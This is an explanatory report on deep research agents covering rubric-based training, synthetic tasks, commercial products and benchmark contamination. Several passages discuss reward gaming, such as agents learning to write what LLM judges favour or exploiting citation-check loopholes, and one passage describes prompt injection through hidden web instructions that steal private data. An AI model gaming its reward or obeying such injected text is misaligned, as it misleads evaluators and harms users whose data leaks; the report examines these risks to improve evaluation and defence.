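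DR Tulu deals with the problem by changing the rubric during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the conference version of the work, the criteria are updated with new information from the agent's searches and differences between its reports. For example, once all 8 reports on Japan give the head-count for 2050, a criterion that rewards including it no longer separates them. If two of the reports point out that the official projection depends on an assumed birth rate, a new criterion could reward that instead. A changing rubric also lets the developer penalise a trick after the model has learned it. But rewards from different stages of training aren't comparable, so the developer needs a separate, fixed test to tell whether the reports are improving.

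Lv and colleagues learned their rubrics from human preferences. They collected more than 5,000 research questions and kept only the two best reports for each, since a pair with an obviously bad report would reveal little about finer differences. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, chose the better report, and at least three judged each pair.

They then used GRPO to train a model that writes rubrics. A rubric gets a reward of +1 if a judge using it gives the higher score to the report that the experts preferred, and −1 if not. There are also smaller penalties for rubrics in the wrong format and smaller rewards for those that another language model rates as coherent and complete. The trained model can write rubrics for new questions without further work by experts. Its rubrics predicted the experts' choices better than general rubrics or ones from a prompted model, and agents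 trained with them improved their scores on DeepResearch Bench.

This ties the reward to human judgement, but only to what the experts noticed. The researchers asked them to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question, and a well-written report with a subtly wrong market estimate could win on all four. The improvement on DeepResearch Bench is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an LLM judge scores that benchmark too, and a model that had learned to write what such judges score highly would do well on it.

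QUEST adds a check on citations. If $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric score and $s_{\text{fact}}$ is the share of checked citations that the cited page supports, the reward is

$$R = 0.75\, s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}\, s_{\text{rubric}}.$$

A report with a rubric score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 if all its citations are supported and 0.6 if none are. A report that scores 0 on the rubric gets no reward, however good its citations, so the model can't collect reward by citing true but irrelevant facts. Some loopholes remain. A report with no citations gets $s_{\text{fact}} = 0$, but one with a single safe citation can get $s_{\text{fact}} = 1$. The checker ignores citations it can't classify as supported or unsupported, so citing an inaccessible page carries no penalty.

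Xie and colleagues tried two simpler scoring methods for reports, and both failed. When a judge rated each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, about half of the reports scored close to 1. When the judge compared each report with a reference report and scored it as a win, tie or loss, the model lost nearly every time. In both cases, most reports in a group would get the same reward, so GRPO would have little to learn from.

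In the final method, the judge sees the candidate report alongside the reference report and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The researchers divide the candidate's weighted total by the sum of the two totals, so a result of 0.5 means the two reports scored equally. They then convert the result into one of five reward levels. A result of 0.5 or higher earns 1, a result below 0.425 earns 0, and three narrow bands in between earn 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This grouping removes many of the tiny differences that GRPO would otherwise magnify.

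### Synthetic tasks: QUEST

Training needs thousands of tasks with matching rubrics, more than experts can write. QUEST generated its tasks with language models, starting from popular search terms on Google Trends. For each topic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web and turned what it found into a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is the overall score, the branches are parts of the task, and each leaf is something a program or a judge can check, such as whether a cited page supports a date. The model wrote the question after it had built the tree.

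Building the requirements before the question ensures that the question has at least one answer and that software can score it. The instructions also ban questions that would take an endless search, such as how many American airports accept digital identification. For checkable tasks, GPT-5 wrote a program that scores an answer against the tree of requirements. For reports, the top branches of the tree are always instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, the same four headings that DeepResearch Bench uses.

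The developers generated 17,000 checkable tasks and kept 5,934 after filtering. They also kept 2,227 of 3,000 report tasks. People then inspected 100 of each kind from the final fine-tuning data, and every component they checked passed at least 96% of the time. In a separate check, the scoring programs agreed with human annotators on 108 of 110 judgements. In the other two, the programs accepted wrong answers. This is more worrying for training than rejecting correct answers, because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass.

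The resulting 35-billion-parameter agent scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of 47.0 for an earlier version of OpenAI's product. Since QUEST had trained on the benchmark's four headings, its developers also ran a blind comparison with human readers. Four annotators ranked reports from four systems on the benchmark's 100 tasks, without knowing which system had written which. The best report got rank 1 and the worst got rank 4:

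| System | Average rank |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.83 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Tongyi's agent came last on most tasks, which is consistent with its training on short answers. The difference of 0.20 in average rank between QUEST and Gemini could be chance on 100 tasks, but the 0.46 difference between QUEST and OpenAI's product is less likely to be. QUEST's result is strong for an open model of its size. However, average ranks don't show how much better one report was than another, and the annotators considered the same four qualities that QUEST was trained on. The ranking is better evidence of which reports people preferred to read than of which were accurate.

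Results from smaller versions of QUEST suggest that searching is easier to teach than writing. After fine-tuning alone, a 2-billion-parameter model was competitive on some short-answer tests but fell far behind on writing reports.

Another approach does without the large model that writes the tasks. One model proposes questions, another tries to solve them, and the two improve together. Earlier versions rewarded the proposer when the solver often failed, but a question can be hard without needing several sources. *Dr. Free* (Hou, 2026) rewards the proposer only if the correct answer is more probable given all the intended passages than given any of the shortcuts tested. For the question about the architect, a single page that named both the author and the architect would be such a shortcut. The method cut the proposer's training time more than sevenfold because the solver no longer had to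 attempt every candidate question repeatedly. So far it has produced only questions with short answers.

### Simulated search: DR Tulu 2

In reinforcement learning on the live web, one attempt at a task often takes more than 100 searches, and one training run can generate about 10 million, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published in December 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2. Ai2 paid around $5,000 in search fees for each training run of the first DR Tulu. Search companies also limit how many queries a customer can send per second, so beyond a certain point adding GPUs doesn't speed up training.

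QUEST reduces the cost by storing search results and pages for reuse, including when a new query closely resembles an old one. DR Tulu 2 removes live search from training altogether. Its developers built a system called DR-Anything, which prepares the tasks and the search collection together:

1. The developers supply a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as company names or users' queries.
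2. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point and uses what it finds to write a question and a way of checking the answer.
3. The system simulates the queries that an agent would probably try on that question, runs them on the web once and adds the pages to the local collection.
4. During training, the agent searches only this collection.

The third step gives the agent a realistic mixture of useful and distracting pages to search. For the Japan question, a collection of only the right statistical tables would make the search too easy. Plausible queries would also bring in news stories, outdated projections and advertisements for nursing homes, which the agent has to learn to skip. Chen and colleagues changed only the collection and got better results by adding such pages than by using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

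In their comparison, search fees came to $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web. Simulation also cut the average wait for searches in each run from 186 seconds to 0.8. These savings don't extend to scoring, which can also be slow. QUEST's checks took about 4 minutes per run on average and up to 30 minutes.

An agent trained in simulation might learn habits that work only there, and earlier researchers had reported this problem. To test for it, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the model with live search and another in simulation, then tested both on the live web. The copy trained in simulation scored 38.2%, against 35.4% for the copy trained with live search. Results vary between training runs, so the 2.8-point lead is weak evidence that simulation is better, but good evidence that it isn't much worse.

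Agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. A likely reason is that a good search engine often finds the answer on the first query, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from a failed search.

The final model, DR-Tulu2-4B, was trained in three such environments: general web search, company filings and scientific literature. It had no recorded runs to imitate and could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt. It averaged 49.3 over the ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open agent. Adding the science and finance environments also raised its scores in other subjects, so at least some of its search skill carries over.

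## The commercial systems since 2024

Most people who use a deep research agent get it as part of a chatbot subscription. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity launched the first major products between December 2024 and February 2025, and all three called them Deep Research. Willison (2025) found in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research* that the three products did effectively the same thing. Since then the companies have often changed the models, sources, controls and prices.

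### The first launches

Google released its product first, on 11 December 2024, in the web version of the Gemini chatbot. Only subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could use it. It showed users a research plan that they could revise before the run began, which ChatGPT did not do at first. According to MSPoweruser's *Gemini's Deep Research, similar to Copilot's Think Deeper, is now on mobile*, the product still used Gemini 1.5 Pro when it reached phones in early 2025.

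OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent built on a version of its o3 model, which it had not yet released in full. It had trained this version with reinforcement learning on tasks that needed a web browser and Python, so the agent could do calculations and plot charts as well as search. The agent could access only the public web and any files or spreadsheets that users attached.

At first, OpenAI's deep research was available only to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month and included 100 queries. In April 2025 OpenAI raised the monthly limit to 250 for Pro subscribers and gave 25 queries to most other paying users and 5 to free users. A Pro subscriber who used every query now paid 80 cents for each instead of $2. Part of the saving came from a "lightweight" version based on a smaller model, o4-mini, which took over when a user had run out of queries on the full version.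 The same user could therefore get reports from two different models in one month under the same product name.

Perplexity, a search company, launched its Deep Research tool on 14 February 2025. The company promised dozens of searches and hundreds of sources per question, according to the launch text in Gilbane's *From the Perplexity blog…* (2025). The main novelty was the price. Anyone could make five queries a day for free, and Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make 500, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025).

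Three days later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, with a mode called DeepSearch that searched posts on the social network X as well as the web. United Nations University gives the initial price as $50 a month, for subscribers to X's Premium+ plan.

### Office files and Chinese products

The next products from American companies gave agents access to office files. Microsoft announced Researcher in March 2025 as part of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researcher combined OpenAI's deep research model with a search of the user's emails, meetings and documents. In September 2025 Microsoft also let users run Researcher on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

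Anthropic launched its Research feature in April 2025. It could search a user's Google email, calendar and documents as well as the web, and from May it could work on a question for up to 45 minutes. In June, Anthropic described the multi-agent design that Research uses.

Several Chinese companies entered the market at about the same time. Alibaba added Deep Research to its Qwen chatbot in May 2025, and in September it released a separate model, Tongyi DeepResearch, for anyone to download. In June, Moonshot launched Kimi-Researcher, an agent that averaged 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released the code for DeerFlow, a research harness that developers could run with a model of their choice. A company that can't send its documents to an outside provider may value a downloadable model or harness more than a slightly higher benchmark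 score.

### ChatGPT's changes in 2026

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI replaced the o3 and o4-mini versions of Deep Research with a model based on GPT-5.2, as Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reported. The update let users limit the agent to certain sites and interrupt it while it worked. It also let the agent use other apps and any source connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to data and tools. These sources can include databases that a customer pays for, and in mid-2026 OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* gave the financial data providers FactSet and PitchBook as examples.

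As of late November 2026, a user of ChatGPT's deep research starts by describing the report and choosing sources. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a plan that the user can edit. The finished report opens in its own viewer with a table of contents, a list of sources and a history of the research. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* also states that the agent can read from connected apps but not write to them.

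It is harder to establish which model runs OpenAI's deep research. OpenAI removed the standard GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT on 12 June, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI promises only "the latest models" on its deep research help page and lets users choose an older one. Xie and colleagues listed the model as GPT-5.6 Sol when they compared QUEST with OpenAI's product. The default is probably that model or a newer one, but the help page doesn't confirm this.

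On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a general agent for long tasks. It can research a topic, work in the user's apps, and produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites. Users can schedule its tasks, so a retailer could ask for a monthly update on Japanese household spending.

At launch, ChatGPT Work ran on three GPT-5.6 models. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balance of speed and power, and Luna as the fast one. Free users could use only Terra. By late November, paying users could choose models including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

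On 9 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that paying users could start deep research inside Work, and that these runs would count against their Work allowance instead of their deep research limit. The announcement was no longer in the release notes at the end of October, so anyone planning to rely on this option may want to check that their account still has it.

### Google's two agents

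In December 2025, Google let outside developers build its agent into their own software. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro that could combine a customer's files with web pages and return its results in JSON, a structured format that other programs can process. For the Japan question, a program could load the population and spending figures from the result directly into a forecasting model.

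In April 2026 Google replaced it with two agents, both based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Research is faster and cheaper, and is meant for products where a user is waiting for the answer. Deep Research Max uses more test-time compute to search, reason and revise. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, suggest running it overnight so that a due diligence report is ready for analysts in the morning.

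Both agents support MCP, produce charts and let the user review the plan. A developer can also turn off web access so that the agent searches only the customer's own data. Haas and Tadepalli offered the agents as a preview to paying developers.

The version in the Gemini app is a separate product with its own models and limits, so an evaluation of "Gemini Deep Research" could refer to the app or to either of the developer agents. In January 2026, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, a report in the app usually took 5 to 10 minutes. Users could add Gmail, Drive and uploaded files as sources, edit the plan and export the report to Google Docs. All users could run it on Gemini's "Thinking" model, and subscribers to the two more expensive plans could choose "Pro". Later in 2026, Xie and colleagues listed Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model behind the Google product they tested.

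### Perplexity's move into a general agent

Perplexity has relied heavily on other companies' models. In February 2026 it moved Deep Research to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Çıtak, 2026, *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*). Subscribers to the $200 Max plan got it first. They later moved to Opus 4.6, while Pro subscribers stayed on 4.5 (Perplexity, *What's new in Advanced Deep Research*).

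The same month, Perplexity launched a general agent called Computer, which divides an assignment among sub-agents and chooses a model for each. According to Semafor's *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent*, Computer used Google's Gemini for deep research. For a while, Perplexity therefore offered deep research with Claude in one product and with Gemini in another.

Perplexity moved Deep Research into Computer in June 2026. The combined product divides the research among more than 20 models and can deliver slide decks and dashboards as well as reports, according to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity Moves Deep Research Into Computer* (2026).

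Perplexity has also sharply cut the number of deep research queries in its $20 plan. The plan allowed 500 a day at launch, and Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* reports that it now includes 20 a month. Agents that run longer on expensive models cost more to provide, which probably explains some of the cut, though Sacra notes that the cut also pushed heavy users towards the $200 plan.

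### Why a score needs a date

The main changes of model are easier to see in order:

| Date | Product | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Feb 2025 | ChatGPT deep research | A version of o3 |
| Apr 2025 | ChatGPT deep research, lightweight | A version of o4-mini |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Dec 2025 | Google's agent for developers | Gemini 3 Pro |
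| Feb 2026 | ChatGPT deep research | Based on GPT-5.2 |
| Feb 2026 | Perplexity Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Apr 2026 | Google's Deep Research and Deep Research Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Jun 2026 | Perplexity Computer | More than 20 models |
| Jul 2026 | ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna |
| Nov 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Several, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Nov 2026 | ChatGPT deep research | "Latest models", unnamed |

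A spring 2025 score for "ChatGPT deep research" is for an agent based on o3, so it is of little use to someone choosing a product now. Even a recent score may not apply to every customer, because the model can depend on the subscription plan.

Companies' own comparisons need care for the same reason. When Google launched its April agents, it compared them with the general models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* points out that OpenAI's deep research product ran on GPT-5.2 at the time, and that Google apparently left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model for search. On one of the tests, Anthropic had reported a higher score for Opus 4.6 than Google did. The Decoder suspects a difference in testing methods, such as whether each model ran in its maker's own harness. Google's figures may be accurate, but they don't show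 how its agents compared with the best alternative a customer could buy.

Developers get somewhat more stable versions. In its programming interface, Google calls its faster agent deep-research-preview-04-2026. The name includes the month of release, so a tester can state exactly which version produced a score. But companies also retire these versions. OpenAI guarantees at least three months' notice for specialised models such as o3-deep-research, and warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. A benchmark that takes six months to publish may therefore describe an agent that is no longer available.

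Anyone who publishes or keeps a score should record the date of the run, the exact product, the subscription plan and the model, if the maker names it. They should also record which sources the agent could use, since an agent with access to a paid financial database isn't doing the same task as one that only has the public web.

### General models now do the same work

In early 2025, buying a deep research product was the obvious way to get an agent that would search for half an hour. Many general models can now search for that long. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts, Google's specialised agent scored 59.2% in December 2025. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.4% for GPT-5.5, both general models. The gap is large, though the testing conditions may have differed. General models also do well at finding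 material for reports. On DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 with built-in search scored higher than the dedicated products.

General products have also adopted the designs of research agents. According to OpenAI, the GPT-6 Pro model in ChatGPT has been able to start several agents on different parts of a task and show the user what each one did since October 2026. This closely resembles the lead agent and sub-agents in Anthropic's research system. Perplexity has gone further by letting the model write its own search programs. These can run many queries in parallel and filter the results before any enter the context window, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines*. Perplexity tried the method on a request for details of 200 software vulnerabilities, a task that needs research but not necessarily a long report.

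The dedicated products still have some advantages. OpenAI recommends deep research over ordinary chat especially when users want explicit control over the sources, and the product's editable plan and list of sources also make a report easier to check. These features belong to the harness and the interface, so a general agent could offer them too. Google still sells separate research agents, which Haas and Tadepalli also present as the first step in larger automated projects, where other software uses the report. Buyers can usefully judge a product by whether it can reach the right sources and return the right kind of output.

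### How to choose a product

Suppose a retailer wants an answer to the Japan question that takes its own sales data into account. It could choose a product as follows:

1. List the private data the agent needs, and rule out products that can't reach them. Microsoft's Researcher is a natural candidate if the data are in Microsoft 365, and the Gemini app if they are in Google Drive. ChatGPT can connect to Drive or Microsoft's SharePoint, but a company's administrator may have blocked either one.

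2. Decide whether the agent should have private data and web access in the same run. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending private data to an outsider, an attack called prompt injection. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode to reduce this risk, but OpenAI restricts deep research when it is on. Google's developer agents can work with the web turned off. The retailer could also do two runs, one on its sales data without the web and one on public statistics, and combine the results itself.

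3. Choose how tightly to control the sources. ChatGPT can search only the sites on a list, or give them priority while still searching the rest of the web. Priority is the better setting for the full question, since a strict list could shut out useful trade surveys.

4. Set a time limit. Ordinary search is enough for one head-count that someone needs during a meeting. A report that can wait 5 to 30 minutes suits the standard products, and one that can wait overnight could use Deep Research Max.

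5. Check the export format. ChatGPT's deep research exports to Word, PDF and Markdown, a plain-text format, and the Gemini app exports to Google Docs. If the retailer wants to change the assumptions about pensions and prices later, it needs a spreadsheet with working formulas, which makes a general agent like ChatGPT Work a better choice. OpenAI advises users to remove sensitive information and check the citations again before they share a report outside the organisation.

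6. Estimate the cost of a usable report, including failed runs and the time needed for checking. A $20 plan with 20 queries costs $1 per query if the retailer uses them all. If only half of the reports are usable, each costs $2. An hour of an analyst's time to check one would cost far more than that, so a more expensive product could be worth buying if its reports take less time to check.

7. Test the remaining products on a few real questions to which the retailer already knows part of the answer. At least one general model with search should be in the test. All the runs should take place in the same week, and the retailer should repeat the test when a maker changes the model.

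## Choosing test tasks and keeping the answers out of reach

A retailer that tests agents on its own questions knows the questions are relevant, but public benchmark developers have to decide whose questions to use, and their choice affects which agents do well. Unlike in most tests of language models, the agent can also search the web during the test, so it may find the answers there.

### Where the tasks come from

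DeepResearch Bench used real chatbot queries only to set its mix of topics. Du and colleagues counted the deep research queries on each topic and kept the same proportions in their 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Specialists wrote the tasks to test the agents' limits, so the tasks may not be typical of what people ask about those topics.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) criticises these tasks for often leaving out the intended reader, the format and the scope. The Japan question, for example, doesn't specify whether the reader is an investor or a retailer.

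LiveResearchBench began with a survey of what professionals, researchers and members of the public would ask a deep research agent. The answers determined the mix of subjects, and hired experts drafted the questions. The experts then refined the questions using suggestions from two deep research products about what needed clarifying. One finished task is to write a history of artistic styles over specified periods, in a formal academic format, for undergraduates. The 100 tasks and their checklists took more than 1,500 hours of human work, or about 15 hours per task.

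Such careful wording makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't test whether an agent notices missing details, as a good one would. Real users often don't know what to specify. People answering a survey may also think of more impressive questions than the ones they actually type.

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) is meant to test everyday life and office work. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, hired crowd workers to write requests and used a language model to filter them. Experts then split each request into subtasks, added demands such as resolving conflicts between sources, and rewrote it as one question. The benchmark has 203 tasks in Chinese and English and took more than 4,500 hours to build. The researchers call the original requests "real-user" queries, but people paid to write requests may not have the needs they describe. Only nine of the tasks are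 about everyday facts, and the rest cover subjects such as company research, financial markets and government data. The tasks are still hard, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%.

FutureSearch, a research company, took about 40% of the tasks in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) from questions it had researched for clients. This benchmark is different from DeepResearch Bench, despite the similar name. Other benchmarks start from experts' published articles or, like DRBench Pro, from Wikipedia.

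### DRACO: a vendor's own traffic

Perplexity has a source of tasks that most researchers lack: tens of millions of requests to its own deep research product. *DRACO* (2026) describes how the company turned some of them into 100 tasks:

1. The developers sampled 1,000 English requests from September and October 2025. To find difficult ones, they looked for users who had reacted badly to the product's answer, for example with a thumbs-down.
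2. A language model removed personal information and cleared up ambiguous wording. No human analyst saw the original requests.
3. The developers used a model to make the requests more specific and often broader. It could add a professional role, an output format, preferred sources, a longer period, or more companies and countries to compare.
4. A model kept only requests that had clear standards for a good answer, a limited scope and enough difficulty.
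5. The developers sampled 100 of these to match the mix of subjects on Perplexity, and in-house specialists reviewed them.

The third step can change a task greatly. After the privacy step, one request was a string of phrases about the industrial automation market, including "robotics adoption rates" and "sales rep implications". The final version specifies Saudi Arabia, the years 2015 to 2025, the companies Siemens and ABB, and a list of preferred sources. Similarly, the query "Japan elderly spending 2050" could become a retail analyst's request for a comparison with South Korea. The developers acknowledge that they may have over-specified the tasks. The tasks reflect real needs, but they don't test how an agent handles requests as people actually write them.

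Twenty-six specialists, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the scoring criteria. For each task, one expert drafted a rubric with help from a language model, which usually took 45 to 60 minutes. A second expert reviewed it and could propose changes or recommend dropping the task. The developers then ran Perplexity Deep Research on the task as a saturation test. A score above 90% meant the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, so both went back to the first expert for revision. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. Finally, another subject specialist and an AI expert checked each rubric and returned about 10%.

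The saturation test only temporarily keeps agents' scores from bunching near the top of the scale. By the time Perplexity published DRACO, the newest version of its product averaged 90.2% on the law tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools averaged 88.6%. Those tasks will soon be of little use for comparing good agents.

Perplexity's product came first overall with 70.5%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 59.8% and Google's agent at 59.0%. The result invites suspicion because Perplexity built the test from its own traffic. Two design choices probably worked against its product, since the requests came from dissatisfied Perplexity users and the saturation test led to harder versions of tasks that Perplexity's agent did well on. Other choices could have helped it. The subjects match the interests of Perplexity's customers, and the developers chose which details to add by studying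 what led to good results on its product. They also represented OpenAI with models from June 2025. DRACO is a good source of realistic tasks, but its ranking needs independent confirmation.

### A web that keeps changing

If one agent scores 60% on a test on the live web in March and another scores 65% in September, the second may be better, or new pages may have made the tasks easier. A site may also have removed the only source for an answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) add in *BrowseComp-Plus* that a live test can't separate the model's contribution from that of a commercial search engine, whose workings are secret and can change at any time.

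The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question, such as asking for Japan's population projections as of 30 June 2026. This keeps the correct answer from changing, but the agent still searches today's web. In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes used newer figures than the question allowed. Filtering search results by date helps only partly. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) points out that Perplexity's filter relies on dates in the pages' metadata and can miss pages that have none.

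Some questions in LiveResearchBench contain a placeholder that testers replace with the date of the run, so a model can't have memorised the newest part of the answer. But this also means graders have no fixed answer to check against. With a checklist, they may check that a report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025 without checking that the figures are right. Scores from different months also aren't strictly comparable.

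Testers can also limit the agent to saved copies of web pages. When FutureSearch writes a task, its software runs a branching series of searches and saves the pages it finds, typically 10,000 to 111,000 depending on the type of task. During a test, the agent's query goes to a live Google search. A system called RetroSearch removes every result it has no stored copy of, writes new snippets from the stored text and returns the rest in Google's format. The order of the results still comes from the live search, so it gives the agent a little current information.

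Bosse and colleagues compared average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same simple agent on the live web and in RetroSearch:

| Model | Live web | Frozen pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |

RetroSearch's frozen pages separated strong models from weak ones about as well as the live web did, but they were less dependable for models similar in ability. Every agent fails a task if the crawl missed a crucial page, and the task becomes too easy if the crawl missed the misleading pages. The second problem is harder to prevent because an agent can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Commercial products can't connect to RetroSearch, so it doesn't help someone choose between ChatGPT and Gemini.

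BrowseComp-Plus uses one fixed collection of documents for all its questions. Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp and used OpenAI's o3 to find pages that supported the known answers. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking and completing the evidence, after which 830 questions remained. The researchers added misleading pages by searching for parts of each question, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

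With a collection like this, a researcher can change one component at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a keyword search engine and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning. Replacing GPT-5 with o3 in the second setup lowered the score by 6.6 points, so the choice of search engine mattered more than the choice between these two models. However, 100,195 documents are a tiny part of the web, and dropping questions without good evidence probably removed some of the hardest. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer version that combines BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million web documents.

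Freezing the pages doesn't remove what a model has memorised. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when it had four attempts at each. To address this, the paper introduced 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model got fewer than 2% of them right. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort on both. New models will eventually learn these facts too, so the questions need regular replacement, which takes more human work and breaks the comparison with earlier scores.

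### When an agent finds the answer key

Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can use them. An agent may then find them on the web during a test, which is called search-time contamination. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an early example. OpenAI reported an average score of 67.4% on GAIA, a public test that requires browsing and other tools. It had found that GAIA's answers were "widely leaked online" and had blocked several sites to keep the test fair. OpenAI didn't name the sites, so other testers can't apply the same block.

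Han and colleagues measured the effect on three Perplexity agents. For 1% to 4% of the questions, depending on the test, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which is less than one point on a whole test. However, copies also exist on other sites, and visiting a copy doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer.

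In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked more closely. They searched the record of each run for three signs:

- a search result whose address matched a dataset site, an exam-preparation site or the benchmark's name
- a page that shared a long stretch of exact wording with the question
- a page that, according to an LLM judge, contained both the exact question and the correct answer

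The study ran Tongyi DeepResearch, whose full trajectories are open to inspection, on 6,803 questions from six public tests, mostly in medicine. Checked against human labels on one test, the judge caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions where it had seen only a suspicious web address. If it had done no better on the leaked questions than on the others, its total score of 87.3% would have been about 2.5 points lower. This estimate is rough because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

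The researchers report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure apparently comes from a set of 149 hard biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the questions where no suspicious address appeared. But the judge found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which can account for 2 points at most. On two of the other tests, the agent did worse on questions with a suspicious address than on those without one.

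The researchers also tested three commercial agents on 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Google's agent visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of the questions, and Step Deep Research did so for 9. Google's agent scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added little to its score. The third agent, Valyu, visited no such pages on this exam, probably because it searches curated collections instead of the open web. On a test made from one of those collections, the medical database PubMed, Valyu's leakage rate was at least 65%.

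None of these studies covers long reports, but the same thing could happen there. Du and colleagues put the reports and scores of every agent they tested on a public leaderboard, so an agent given the Japan question could find several earlier answers to it.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways an answer can reach a model. Keeping the test private prevents only one, the leak of the questions themselves into training data. The model may still have learned from the articles behind the questions, from later news that settled them, or from many similar questions. It may also find the answer during the run. Because this last possibility depends on the particular run, the paper recommends checking each run's record and reporting what the check finds with the score.

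### A checklist for assembling a test

1. Collect questions that the intended users have already asked, for example in emails or support requests, and choose among them at random. Remove personal details, but leave some in their original wording to see how agents handle vague requests.

2. In the other tasks, state the reader, scope, date and format. Agents from two different makers can suggest what is still unclear.

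3. Prepare a standard reply for agents that ask questions before starting. Bosse and colleagues used "You decide." Without a reply, a run can end with no report, which happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on some LifeSearch tasks.

4. Have one specialist write the scoring criteria and another review them. Allow plenty of time: LiveResearchBench and LifeSearch took about 15 and 22 hours per task in total.

5. Try the tasks on agents from at least two makers. Revise a task if every agent scores above 90%, and look for mistakes in the criteria if every agent fails.

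6. Run each model without search where possible. If it can answer from memory, the task doesn't test research.

7. Use the live web, within a single week, to compare finished products, and a frozen collection to compare models or search engines within one harness.

8. Keep the tasks, criteria and earlier reports off public sites. If a task comes from a published market study, block that study, or leave the task out when a product has no way to block it. Record the blocked sites with the scores.

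9. Save every query and page address that the product reveals. Check the pages for long passages from the question and for the answer, then report the score with and without the affected tasks.

10. Replace some of the tasks in each round and keep the rest. Run at least one unchanged agent on both the old and new tasks, so that a harder set doesn't look like a decline in quality.

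## Testing with questions that have a short, checkable answer

The easiest way to score a research agent is to give it questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. For example, the agent might have to name a paper from a certain language-processing conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Finding the paper could require checking the authors' backgrounds for thousands of papers. But anyone who has the title can confirm it in minutes, and an LLM judge only has to compare the agent's answer with the answer key.

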